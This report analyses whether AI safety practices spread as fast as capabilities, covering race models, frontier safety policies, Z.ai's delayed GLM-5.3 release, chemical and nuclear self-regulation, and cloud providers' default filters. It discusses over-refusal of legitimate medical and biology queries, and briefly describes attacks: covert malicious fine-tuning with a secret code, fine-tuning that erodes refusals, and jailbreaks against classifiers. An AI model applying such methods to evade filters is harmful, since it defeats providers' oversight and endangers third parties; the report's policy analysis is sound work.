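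The race becomes more dangerous when teams know one another's progress. With *μ* and *e* still at 1 and every team's capability public, the risk is 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. A leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a weak and reckless team becomes less likely to win.

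In this model only the winner can cause a disaster, so it doesn't cover a criminal with an older AI model or a firm that accidentally damages an AI model's refusals. But it does show how competitors behind the frontier can increase risk without causing an accident themselves, by making the leader less careful.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of a catastrophe that would hit everyone does not restrain competing AI companies. A company that holds back will still suffer the catastrophe if its rival causes it, so the danger doesn't affect the decision and both companies race, however large the catastrophe would be. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a less bleak result with two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment. When the firms are level, they pause if their AI is not too far ahead of what safety research and institutions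 can handle, but race if it is further ahead. Whether a shared danger restrains competitors thus depends on how they interact and how far AI is already ahead of safety research and institutions.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidizing safety-conscious developers does not reliably improve safety unless they are much more safety-conscious than their competitors.

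### When sharing safety knowledge makes things worse

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows how sharing safety knowledge can go wrong between rivals. This complicates the case for sharing the leaders' knowledge with everyone, which seems obvious if that knowledge is a best-shot good.

In the model, two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology and may advance a level over time. In every period, it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying a more powerful version makes a state more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At the third level, the technology is completely safe. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −*e*, and each state's payoff in a disaster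 is −1. Since *e* is between 0 and 1, both states would rather lose than have a disaster.

Safety improvements make each deployment less dangerous, but they can also lead a state to deploy something it had considered too risky, an effect called **risk compensation**. In one calculation with fairly low enmity (*e* = 0.3) and one state ahead, Stafford and colleagues vary the chance that each use of the most powerful available version causes a disaster. Above about 20 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which neither state uses that version. Below about 17 per cent, both states always use it. Research that lowers the danger from just over 20 to just under 17 per cent therefore increases the overall risk. Further improvements reduce the risk again, because both states already use that version whenever they can.

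In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) call the corresponding problem in alignment research the "dangerous valley". A partly successful method may make a system seem safe enough to release before it is.

The advice on sharing safety methods depends on how hostile the rivals are. Bitter rivals may already be deploying their most dangerous technology, in which case even a small safety improvement helps. Sharing is most likely to backfire between rivals who are still holding that technology back. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a method until it substantially reduces the danger, or concentrate on making a less powerful version of the technology safer so that states choose it instead.

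They also find that the most dangerous laggard may be a state that is only partly behind, with workable technology and a strong dislike of losing, because it has the most reason to cut corners. A state with no realistic chance of winning gives up, and one that has caught up can achieve the same performance more safely. Helping the state in between catch up can reduce the danger, but helping a hopeless laggard become a serious competitor can increase it.

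A clinic isn't racing a rival for a decisive advantage, so these results apply mainly to states and perhaps to developers close behind the frontier. Risk compensation could still occur on a small scale, since a receptionist may stop checking the work of the clinic's assistant if it makes fewer obvious mistakes. But most small deployers already use AI whether or not they can test it, so they resemble the states that deploy in any case. Sharing tests and safer settings with them is much less likely to backfire than sharing a partial improvement with a government that has been holding back a weapon.

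A leader can also share knowledge in return for restraint. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which a laggard gives up one dangerous technology and receives other discoveries from the leader. Their precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to seek them and get help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, though military alliances also helped limit the number. In the model, the bargain can last because the laggard could resume the race if the leader stopped sharing. Such a bargain might work with a few governments or large developers, but it is hard to see how leaders could make one with thousands of deployers they can't identify.

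### Are the worst dangers confined to the frontier?

If only the most capable models could cause a catastrophe, the fourth premise would be much weaker. This objection is strongest for dangers that require an AI to be ahead of all others. A misaligned AI that tried to take control from people would have to overcome governments, companies and other AI systems. A lagging developer's older model would face AI systems more capable than itself, so it would be unlikely to succeed.

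Other dangers, such as a pathogen or an attack on outdated software, require AI to reach a fixed level of ability. At first only frontier models can contribute to such a catastrophe, but the ability then spreads to other models. For general ability and hacking, this has taken months rather than years.

To include this delay in the numerical example, suppose a dangerous ability appears at the leading developers in January and reaches the laggards in July, with the same yearly risks as at the starting point. The chance of a catastrophe in the first year falls from 39.7 per cent to 22.5 per cent, but in the second year it returns to 39.7 per cent. A delay by itself only postpones most of the risk. If society used the six months to build defences that cut all later risks by 90 per cent, the chance would be 2.7 per cent in the first year and about 5 per cent in the second.

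Even with access to a capable model, someone who wants to release a pathogen needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so a laggard's risk may rise only slightly when the model becomes available. The central disagreement about biological catastrophes is over how much the risk rises. People who think the model supplies the hardest missing part should worry about laggards, while those who think laboratory skill is the main obstacle have reason to use a figure much closer to 0.0001 per cent.

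### Could the leaders' AI protect everyone else?

The leaders will usually have better AI than the attackers, so perhaps they can use the diffusion lag to protect everyone else. In the numerical example, this protection lowers total risk far more than perfect safety at the leading developers would, because it reduces the risk from everyone.

Varian's analysis of attackers and defenders helps explain when this could work. The system's chance of surviving depends on the defender's effort *x* minus the attacker's effort *y*. Defence costs *c* per unit and protects something worth *v*, while attack costs *d* per unit and would gain *w*. If *c*/*v* is smaller than *d*/*w*, the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough effort to deter a new attack. If it is larger, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can and still faces attacks.

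AI lowers the cost of both attack and defence. Cheap open-weight models reduce *d*, so the leaders' help is decisive only if it reduces *c* by more. This has to hold for every potential victim, because an attacker can choose among them. It may hold for a large bank with its own security staff but not for a small hospital with old equipment. The hospital doesn't benefit from a leading company's better model until somebody installs the repairs.

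Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies invest too little in society's ability to withstand AI failures because they bear the costs while the benefits are spread widely. He adds that uncertainty makes cooperation harder. In experiments on climate change, people who would have preferred to cooperate contributed too little when they didn't know where the threshold for catastrophe was. Blomquist and colleagues point to an exception, in which a state gains so much from a shared good that it provides the good whatever others do. A leading developer might similarly repair open-source software for everyone because its own products depend on it.

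Defenders also need time, and a race to stay ahead can leave them with less of it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers replace their models twice as fast, safety researchers have only half as long to use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. The same applies to people who use AI to repair software. A leader that speeds up to protect others may gain a better defensive model but leave defenders less time to use it before the next dangerous ability spreads.

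The 90 per cent reduction in the example is generous, and it assumes that defences work equally well against every danger. If they left half of the risk untouched, the yearly total would be about 24 per cent instead of 5. Software repairs could leave such a gap because they do nothing against pathogens, which require measures such as early detection, protective equipment and vaccines.

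## How safety practices spread

The argument's fifth premise is that safety practices spread more slowly than capabilities. A test that Anthropic has developed for its own models protects a clinic's patients only if the clinic, or its software supplier, uses the test too. The best open-weight models are months behind the leading models, so the premise is wrong only if safety practices also reach new developers and deployers within months.

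Safety practices probably spread more slowly than capabilities. Anyone who downloads the weights of GLM-5.3 can use its hacking ability without knowing how Z.ai produced it. But monitoring a model is work that somebody has to do every week, and that person needs time, knowledge and the authority to act on what they find.

### Channels and what they require

Practices can move between organisations through at least seven channels. Each of them requires something at the receiving end.

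| Channel | How a practice travels | What it needs at the receiving end |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Developers and researchers publish tests, methods and policies | Someone who can adapt them to a different product |
| Staff who change jobs | Specialists take their skills to a new employer | Money to hire them and managers who listen |
| Customers' demands | Buyers ask for evidence of safety before they sign | Buyers who can judge the evidence and suppliers who can produce it |
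| Insurers | Insurers charge careful customers less or refuse careless ones | A policy that covers AI and records that the insurer can check |
| Industry bodies | Members agree on standards and compare results | Staff time and a willingness to accept criticism |
| Imitation | Companies copy what a leader visibly does | Enough insight to copy the parts that don't show |
| Law | A government imposes a duty | Staff who can comply and a regulator who checks |

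Publishing is the easiest way to spread safety practices, but companies that build products on open models often struggle to use what others publish. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco in November 2024. There were few shared standards, and many safety tools duplicated one another or didn't work together, so adding safeguards took extra time and money. New uses also appeared faster than anyone could update the tools. For example, after doctors began using speech-to-text programs to record consultations, researchers found invented treatments in patients' records. Users of hosted models have fewer of these problems because the models usually come with some filters. The meeting's organisers favour open models, which makes their account of the difficulties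 more credible.

Hiring is harder still for a small firm. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, puts the usual size of a security team at 1 to 1.5 full-time staff per hundred employees. At that rate, a software company with five employees could justify two or three hours of a specialist's time a week. The essay also estimates that only a few dozen people do fundamental work on protecting model weights and the systems that train and run models, so very few companies can hire one. Its author thinks most other safety work doesn't need such rare skills and that people could learn it if employers paid for the training.

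Customers and insurers could put pressure on companies that are able to adopt safety practices but unwilling to, though they currently have little information to judge those companies by. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that public information will never be enough, because many details of a company's safety work are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. They want independent auditors to see the confidential material and publish their conclusions, as accountants do for a company's finances. They also want governments to require such audits when they buy AI, and to decide insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. Such exclusions remove an insurer's reason to ask how a customer tests its AI.

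The proposal covers systems up to a year behind the state of the art, which would include the best Chinese open-weight models. A clinic would benefit from an audit only indirectly, by choosing a supplier that had passed one, and the audit would not cover how the clinic used the product.

Laws can reach companies that ignore all the other channels, but so far they have mostly required what the leading developers already do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with rules elsewhere, finds that the bills that passed were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Anthropic endorsed the law and approves of its exemption for smaller companies.

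### Copying the document without the practice

An organisation can adopt a safety policy in an afternoon by copying another organisation's and changing the name. Several American states require school districts to have a policy on AI, and some supply a model text. But the cybersecurity practitioner's essay points out that these rules often don't define an adequate policy. A district can therefore comply even if nobody there has tested the tutoring program its pupils use.

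Developers can take a similar shortcut by starting from METR's draft "AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI", which METR offers alongside its collection *Published company policies*. The draft could save a small developer weeks of writing, but the developer would still have to build the tests, pay for the computing power to run them and give somebody the power to stop a release. Counting documents is therefore a reasonable way to measure how far the idea of safety testing has spread, though it is a poor guide to how much testing developers do.

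### Frontier safety policies since 2023

A frontier safety policy sets out how a developer will test its models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. There were three policies when METR first compared them in August 2024. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

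METR also counted how many of the 12 policies contained each of nine elements.

| Element | Policies that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of released models | 12 |
| Some form of oversight, inside or outside the company | 12 |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 |
| Protection of the weights against theft | 11 |
| Thresholds of dangerous ability that call for new safeguards | 9 |
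| A timetable for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The three universal elements are easy to promise in general terms. The less common ones would demand more, since thorough tests take skilled work and a promise to halt can make a company lose its place in the market. Most policies cover AI that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or speed up AI research. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, concentrates instead on narrower dangers, such as discrimination and insecure code.

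The number of policies grew from one to 12 in just over two years, which is quick for a voluntary practice. But most of the 12 companies are large or well funded, and the policies spread much more slowly to the rest of the industry. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that signed the Seoul commitments but had published no framework by December 2025. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI are Chinese. The others are Mistral, the American company Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). By July 2026, more than two years after signing, it still had no published framework, and neither did DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

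A missing document doesn't prove that a company takes no precautions. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both have safety teams, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave them a little credit for this. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after China's main AI conference in July, found that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as legal compliance. Chinese regulators have concentrated on forbidden political content from AI, so developers have strong legal reasons to filter it and weaker ones to test whether their models help with weapons. This may be changing, as Concordia AI reported in September that the regulator had drawn attention to biological dangers and loss of control over AI.

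Several people the Asia Society consulted blamed American limits on chip sales for leaving Chinese developers with too little computing power for safety tests. That is plausible for tests that need a lot of computing power, but it doesn't explain why a developer would lack a safety framework, since writing one takes almost none.

Even when a company has a safety framework, it is hard to tell how much of it the company follows. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists Anthropic and xAI as having put most of their frameworks into effect, based on the companies' own survey answers. OpenAI's work was still in progress, and the extent was unclear at Google DeepMind and Meta. In July 2026 the institute's reviewers found that xAI had no defined authority for safety decisions and no body to oversee them, which made the thresholds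 in its framework "effectively non-binding". Either xAI's practice had worsened within months or its survey answers had overstated what it had done.

### The retreat from pledges to pause

The leading developers have also changed their policies while others were deciding whether to copy them. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. In version 3.0, from February 2026, it replaced its commitment to pause unilaterally if safeguards fell behind with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's revised framework also lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Google DeepMind has in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its policy, and Meta has weakened its own. These four companies wrote half of the eight policies in which METR found conditions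 for halting development, so METR's count overstates how firm the industry's promises are.

Karnofsky's deployment problem is a respectable reason for the change, since a careful developer that stops may be overtaken by a careless one. But companies that copy the new policies also copy the clause that lets them relax their standards when a competitor does. If every company uses that clause, the least careful one can lower the standards of all the others.

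Conditional promises could also work in the other direction if each company could see that the others had stopped. Anthropic and OpenAI said in 2026 that they would support the option of a pause, and so did Google DeepMind's chief executive. All three made the pause depend on a simultaneous and verifiable halt by well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China. None has said what would trigger it or who would judge whether it could end.

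Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that several of the institute's reviewers are prominent advocates of stronger action against AI risk. Their views could well have influenced their grades. This possible bias matters less for the companies' retreat from their pledges, which anyone can verify by comparing successive versions of the policies.

Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models, because businesses that use them can choose the safety controls that suit their own circumstances. That answer works only for customers with the expertise to make the choice, such as a large bank, and customers like the clinic don't have it.

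### Z.ai's two-week delay

A company without a safety framework may still copy other developers' safety practices, as Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 shows. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for further safety work because the model had become better at hacking than intended. Selected security partners tested it in the meantime. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the weights were released on 28 August.

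Like the leading American developers, Z.ai tested for a dangerous ability before the full release, gave defenders access first and told the public why. But it had not published a threshold, so outsiders couldn't know which test result would have justified a longer delay. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, a technical description that accompanies the weights, says hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" and gives the model's scores on three hacking tests. It doesn't give the results of the safety evaluation or describe any change Z.ai made because of it.

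The delay was also limited to the full model's weights. Subscribers and API customers could already use the hosted model before its weights were available, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, before those of the full model. People had already been using that version under the name Ox Alpha without knowing who had made it. If the smaller model shares much of the larger one's hacking ability, delaying the larger one's weights achieved less.

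After the two weeks, Z.ai differed most from the leaders in how much control it kept over its model. OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at hacking. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it would lose control over how people modify and use GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2's permissive MIT licence with a different one for GLM-5.3, but a licence doesn't stop people who are willing to break it. The extra work also didn't make the safeguards robust, since Anthropic's researchers later got past them in most tests.

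Z.ai may have had motives besides imitation. The American government appeared to be considering rules for open models at the time, so a show of caution could have helped any company that publishes model weights. Calling a model too dangerous to release immediately also advertises how capable it is.

Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public in the spring because of its hacking ability. Whatever the motive, Z.ai followed with a weaker version of the same precaution within about four months, and Moonshot took its own precautions against hacking with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The fifth premise therefore doesn't hold for every practice. A precaution that competitors can see and easily adopt can spread about as fast as the capability that prompted it. Thresholds set in advance, independent checks and the authority to refuse a release have taken years to spread, and many developers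 still lack them.

This may be why the safety gap between companies hasn't closed. Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that the best performers were pulling further ahead when the institute published its index in December 2025. Some of that gap may be in what companies disclose rather than what they do.

### What deployers have adopted

Deployers publish much less than developers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of public information about 30 prominent AI agents, gives a partial view. For 25 of the agents, the makers had published no results from their own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about tests by outsiders. Most of these products run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the underlying model had usually gone through extensive tests even when the product had not.

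Companies that publish no test results may still have run tests. Many regard the results as confidential, and some may fear that publishing them would help attackers. But a clinic choosing between two agents can't use results it never sees, and customers' demands do little to spread safety practices as long as suppliers have no results to show. The index also selected well-known products, so it provides no information about practices at the thousands of small firms that build an agent for a single customer.

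The IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy, and Credo AI, which sells software for overseeing AI, surveyed more than 670 professionals in 45 countries for their *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*. About 77 per cent said their organisation was working on AI governance, meaning the rules and responsibilities for its use of AI. The share was close to 90 per cent among organisations already using AI and about 30 per cent among those not yet using it.

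These figures almost certainly overstate how far deployers in general have got with governance. A privacy association mostly reaches organisations that employ somebody to deal with privacy, which are larger and more regulated than average. A clinic or a five-person software company has no such employee and is unlikely to be in the sample. An organisation could also report that it is "working on" governance after a single committee meeting.

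Around half of the governance professionals in the survey worked in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed* infers from this that paperwork is spreading quickly while technical skill remains with the developers. The inference may be right, but the survey is weak evidence for it because it was run by a privacy association, which would find many lawyers and privacy officers whatever the true distribution. The essay also cites an IBM survey in which 26 per cent of companies had a chief AI officer, up from about 11 per cent two years earlier, but making someone responsible for AI does not give them the means to test it.

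A better survey would ask whether anybody at the organisation tested the AI product with its own data or read the logs in the last month, and whether anyone has ever stopped a launch. It would also report firms with fewer than 50 employees separately. The answers would show whether the premise holds for the clinic, which can't be determined from the existing figures.

### Chemical plants and nuclear plants

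Other dangerous industries have tried to spread safety practices among companies of very different quality. Two American attempts turned out differently.

In the late 1980s the Chemical Manufacturers Association required its members to join Responsible Care, a programme of good practice in areas such as pollution, transport and worker safety. The industry wanted to regain public trust after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members' plants with those of other chemical companies over about a decade. Members improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

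King and Lenox attribute this to the lack of explicit sanctions. All members benefited from the programme's reputation, including those that changed nothing. In those years the association relied on members' own reports and didn't send outside inspectors, so neighbours and customers couldn't tell which members were careful. Companies with poor records had the most to gain from joining. The Seoul commitments have created a similar incentive, since a developer gets some credit for signing whether or not it then produces a framework.

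The programme may have reduced accidents more than pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that membership substantially reduced accidents at chemical plants. Companies may take voluntary codes more seriously when they would bear the losses themselves, which would explain the difference. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, while much of the harm from emissions falls on its neighbours. By the same logic, the software shop will probably adopt a check that stops an agent from deleting its customer's database before it adopts one that stops the agent from attacking a stranger's server.

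The nuclear industry took a different approach after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station. That year the companies that ran American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Rees (1994) gives the standard account in *Hostages of Each Other*. INPO regularly sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to watch people work at each plant and grade it. It keeps the grades from the public but shows the industry's chief executives how their plants compare, so an executive with a bad grade has to face the people whose opinions matter most to them.

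Plant owners also had financial and regulatory reasons, beyond embarrassment, to heed INPO. They buy insurance from a company that they jointly own, and this insurer takes INPO's assessments into account. Federal law makes all reactor owners contribute if one of them has an accident too costly for its own insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also close a plant, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after operators had slept on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the owner's management, and the company's chairman and president left in 1988.

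The evidence that INPO worked is weaker in one respect than the evidence that Responsible Care didn't, because every operator belonged to INPO and nobody can compare members with non-members. American plants became safer, but the government tightened its own rules in the same years, so it is uncertain how much INPO contributed. INPO's mechanism is still more plausible than Responsible Care's. Inspectors could find out whether a plant followed the practice, several parties could punish it if it didn't, and every owner stood to lose money from another's accident.

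Frontier AI developers currently look more like the chemical companies. They write their own policies and largely judge their own compliance. Outside evaluators have gained deeper access to some of them, but the Future of Life Institute found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. No industry body can penalise a member, and Anthropic doesn't pay if xAI has an accident. The companies share a reputation to some extent, since a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all. But the nuclear industry had the same incentive before Three Mile Island and set up INPO only after the accident.

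The nuclear model could still work for a small group of developers. Everyone knows who they are, and a government can order them to stop, as the US Commerce Department did with Fable 5. Joint insurance and inspections by a common body would give each company a reason to care how the others behave. Including Chinese developers would be much harder, because they have a different regulator and little reason to let American competitors' staff inspect them. Inspection also becomes much less effective after a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can then stop people from running the model.

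There are too many AI deployers for peer inspection, and most have never heard of one another. The essay on AI safety at deployers cites banking as a precedent. In 2011, American regulators told banks to check every quantitative model they relied on, including ones they had bought, and to have people who had not built the model challenge it. Small banks could do less, but were still expected to do some checking. This could work because supervisors already visited the banks and could ask to see the results.

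Some AI deployers also answer to outsiders who could inspect their work. A clinic has a health regulator and an insurer, and either could ask how often the clinic's AI assistant underrates urgent messages, if its staff knew enough to ask. The software shop has only its customer, who hired it because it knew more about software. People who use AI to do harm won't let inspectors in, so safety practices won't reach them this way.

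## Safeguards that are on by default

A safeguard run by another company can protect a deployer who has never heard of it. When a clinic's software sends a patient's message to a hosted model, the message and the model's answer both pass through computers that belong to the model's developer or to a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power and sells access to models. Whichever company owns the computers can check both, block either and close the clinic's account, and the clinic doesn't have to install anything or choose a setting.

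Default safeguards require less of a lagging deployer than any of the channels that spread safety practices, because the deployer needs no specialist or budget to use them. How much they achieve depends on which dangers the developer can recognise from outside the deployment and which safeguards it lets the deployer switch off.

### The layers of a hosted model

The first safeguard is trained refusals, which the developer creates once and which apply to every customer. A deployer can't switch them off on a hosted service, though fine-tuning may weaken them where the service offers it. Refusals don't need a second program, so they add almost nothing to the cost or delay of each request. However, the model also turns down some legitimate requests.

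Input and output filters are separate, usually smaller models that check the request and the answer. The developer runs some of them and the cloud provider others. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, trained on examples generated from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden, cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design. But they required 23.7 per cent more computing and raised the share of real requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs much less computing. A very light check, which reuses signals the main model has already computed, screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computing. This system flags 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, and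 according to *Exstill*, Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1 per cent to computing.

More thorough checks take longer. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content for a model that reasons about whether the content breaks OpenAI's rules. To avoid delaying answers, OpenAI sometimes runs the model's check in parallel, so a user may see an answer before the check finishes.

Even when only one request in 2,000 is wrongly refused, the refusals fall mostly on people whose ordinary work resembles misuse. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. A blocked question goes to a less capable model, Opus 5, so the user still gets an answer. In August Anthropic narrowed the filter, which reduced switches to Opus 5 by about 85 per cent in its tests. Everyday questions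 about symptoms and laboratory results now mostly get through, but Fable 5 still isn't usable for professional drug development.

Deployers also need to know when a filter has acted. Anthropic at first hid a Fable 5 safeguard against using the model to develop other leading language models. The company reasoned that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, and that it could release a hidden one sooner and aim it more narrowly. It then reversed the decision and called it "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. If a hidden safeguard made a clinic's assistant worse, the clinic would probably blame the model or its own instructions.

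Providers run account checks to establish who their customers are, and deployers can't opt out. Since 2025, for example, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with an official identity document before they can use some of its advanced models. Verification takes an honest customer a few minutes, but one whose country or documents don't qualify is refused access. The check doesn't protect anyone from a criminal who has another company's API key, such as those that the ShinyHunters affiliates stole.

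Monitoring looks for patterns after the fact. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to models through a service called Bedrock. It keeps all Bedrock traffic with Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days so that software can search it for abuse. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* adds that AWS staff may review flagged traffic. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic. The main drawback for a hospital is reduced privacy, and some eligible customers can get an exemption. Microsoft also lets approved customers remove human review, but warns that its abuse detection may then be less accurate. Monitoring also adds considerably to the provider's computing, by about 20 per cent in OpenAI's case.

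When AWS suspects a violation, it sends questions to the email address on the account and may suspend access if nobody replies. A small clinic whose account still lists a former employee's address could lose its assistant without seeing the warning.

Services that offer fine-tuning can screen the training data, and customers can't turn this off. OpenAI did so when it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023. Customers may have to wait or replace rejected examples. Screening can fail because fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, as Qi and colleagues showed, and because a determined customer can disguise harmful examples. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's service to teach GPT-4 a secret code, then trained it on harmful exchanges written in that code. Each example looked innocuous, yet the finished model followed 99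 per cent of harmful instructions in the code. Providers therefore have to test the finished model too, though even that test would miss a code the provider didn't know about.

The last layer limits what an agent may do, and is the one the deployer controls most. Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code asks permission before it changes files or runs most commands, but the user can switch these requests off. Many people have reason to, because constant requests are tiresome and people soon approve them without reading. Anthropic reported in 2025 that, in its own use, confining the agent to a closed-off part of the computer cut these requests by 84 per cent. Defaults of this kind do not help the five-person software shop if it gives the agent the password to a customer's live database, because the agent's actions then look authorised.

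### What three cloud services switch on

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. By default, Microsoft checks requests and answers for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and blocks whatever its software rates as medium or high severity. It also checks requests for jailbreaks. Any customer can change the thresholds, but needs Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off. Microsoft considers applications only from customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme.

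The protection is weaker for some other models in Microsoft's catalogue. According to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, which describes the older version of its website for developers, the filter is on by default but the deployer can switch it off. The filter doesn't run if the deployer connects to the model through a different programming interface. Microsoft may charge separately for filtering, and it also charges for blocked requests.

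Google, by contrast, turns off its adjustable filters for ordinary harmful content by default on Gemini 2.5 and later models because it considers the models safe enough without them, according to its *Safety settings*. Separate protections against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons are always active, according to *Understand and configure safety settings*. It is easy to misread which filters are on, because Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* also lists "Off" as the default but marks blocking at medium as the default in one of its programming examples.

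An AWS customer has to create a set of filters, called a guardrail, and name it in each request, as Amazon's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains. A company can make a guardrail compulsory for all its staff's requests, according to Enterprise AI World's *AWS Introduces New Policy Guardrails for Safeguarding GenAI*, but someone there has to know the option exists.

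| Service | Filters for ordinary harmful content | Protection that is active without the customer's help |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, OpenAI models | On; removal needs approval | Filters, jailbreak check and abuse monitoring |
| Gemini API | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later | Blocks on child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons |
| Amazon Bedrock | Off until the customer creates a guardrail | Abuse detection, including for child sexual abuse images |

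Readers can't tell from the documentation which service is safest, since a model with good refusals may need fewer filters. But a small deployer that moves from Azure to Bedrock could lose a layer of protection without noticing. It may also have no record of what its assistant did, because AWS leaves the customer's own Bedrock logs off by default. Even if Amazon had screened a clinic's traffic for criminal use, the clinic could find that nobody had kept the records it needed to look for its own mistakes.

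Strict defaults cause problems in medicine too. A reply on a Microsoft support forum concerns a healthcare organisation whose clinicians needed phrases that the filters blocked. It advises the organisation to apply for modified filters and to submit risk assessments, proof of compliance with privacy law, and plans for storage and audit logs. Unlike a large hospital, a small clinic doesn't have staff who can prepare these documents.

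### Evidence that defaults beat advice

Website encryption is the most encouraging precedent. It stops people on the same network from reading or altering what passes between a browser and a site, and for years experts urged site owners to use it. Browsers need a certificate to confirm that a server belongs to the site's address, and owners had to buy one, install it by hand and remember to renew it. In December 2015 the nonprofit service Let's Encrypt began offering free certificates to the public. A program on the server requests a certificate, proves that it controls the address (for instance by placing a file there), installs the certificate and renews it before its 90-day term ends.

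Fewer than 40 per cent of page loads used encryption when Let's Encrypt opened. The share was 58 per cent by June 2017 and 81 per cent by February 2020, according to the service's own announcements. In *Let's Encrypt*, Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019) report that by 2019 the service had more valid certificates in use than all other browser-trusted issuers combined.

Free certificates helped encryption spread, and so did pressure from Google. It began to rank encrypted sites slightly higher in 2014, and from July 2018 its Chrome browser labelled all unencrypted pages "not secure". Many site owners never dealt with Let's Encrypt themselves because their hosting company turned on encryption for them. In April 2016 WordPress.com did this for more than a million of its customers' web addresses. Automation made encryption cheap enough for hosting companies to provide it to every customer, including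 those who didn't know what a certificate was.

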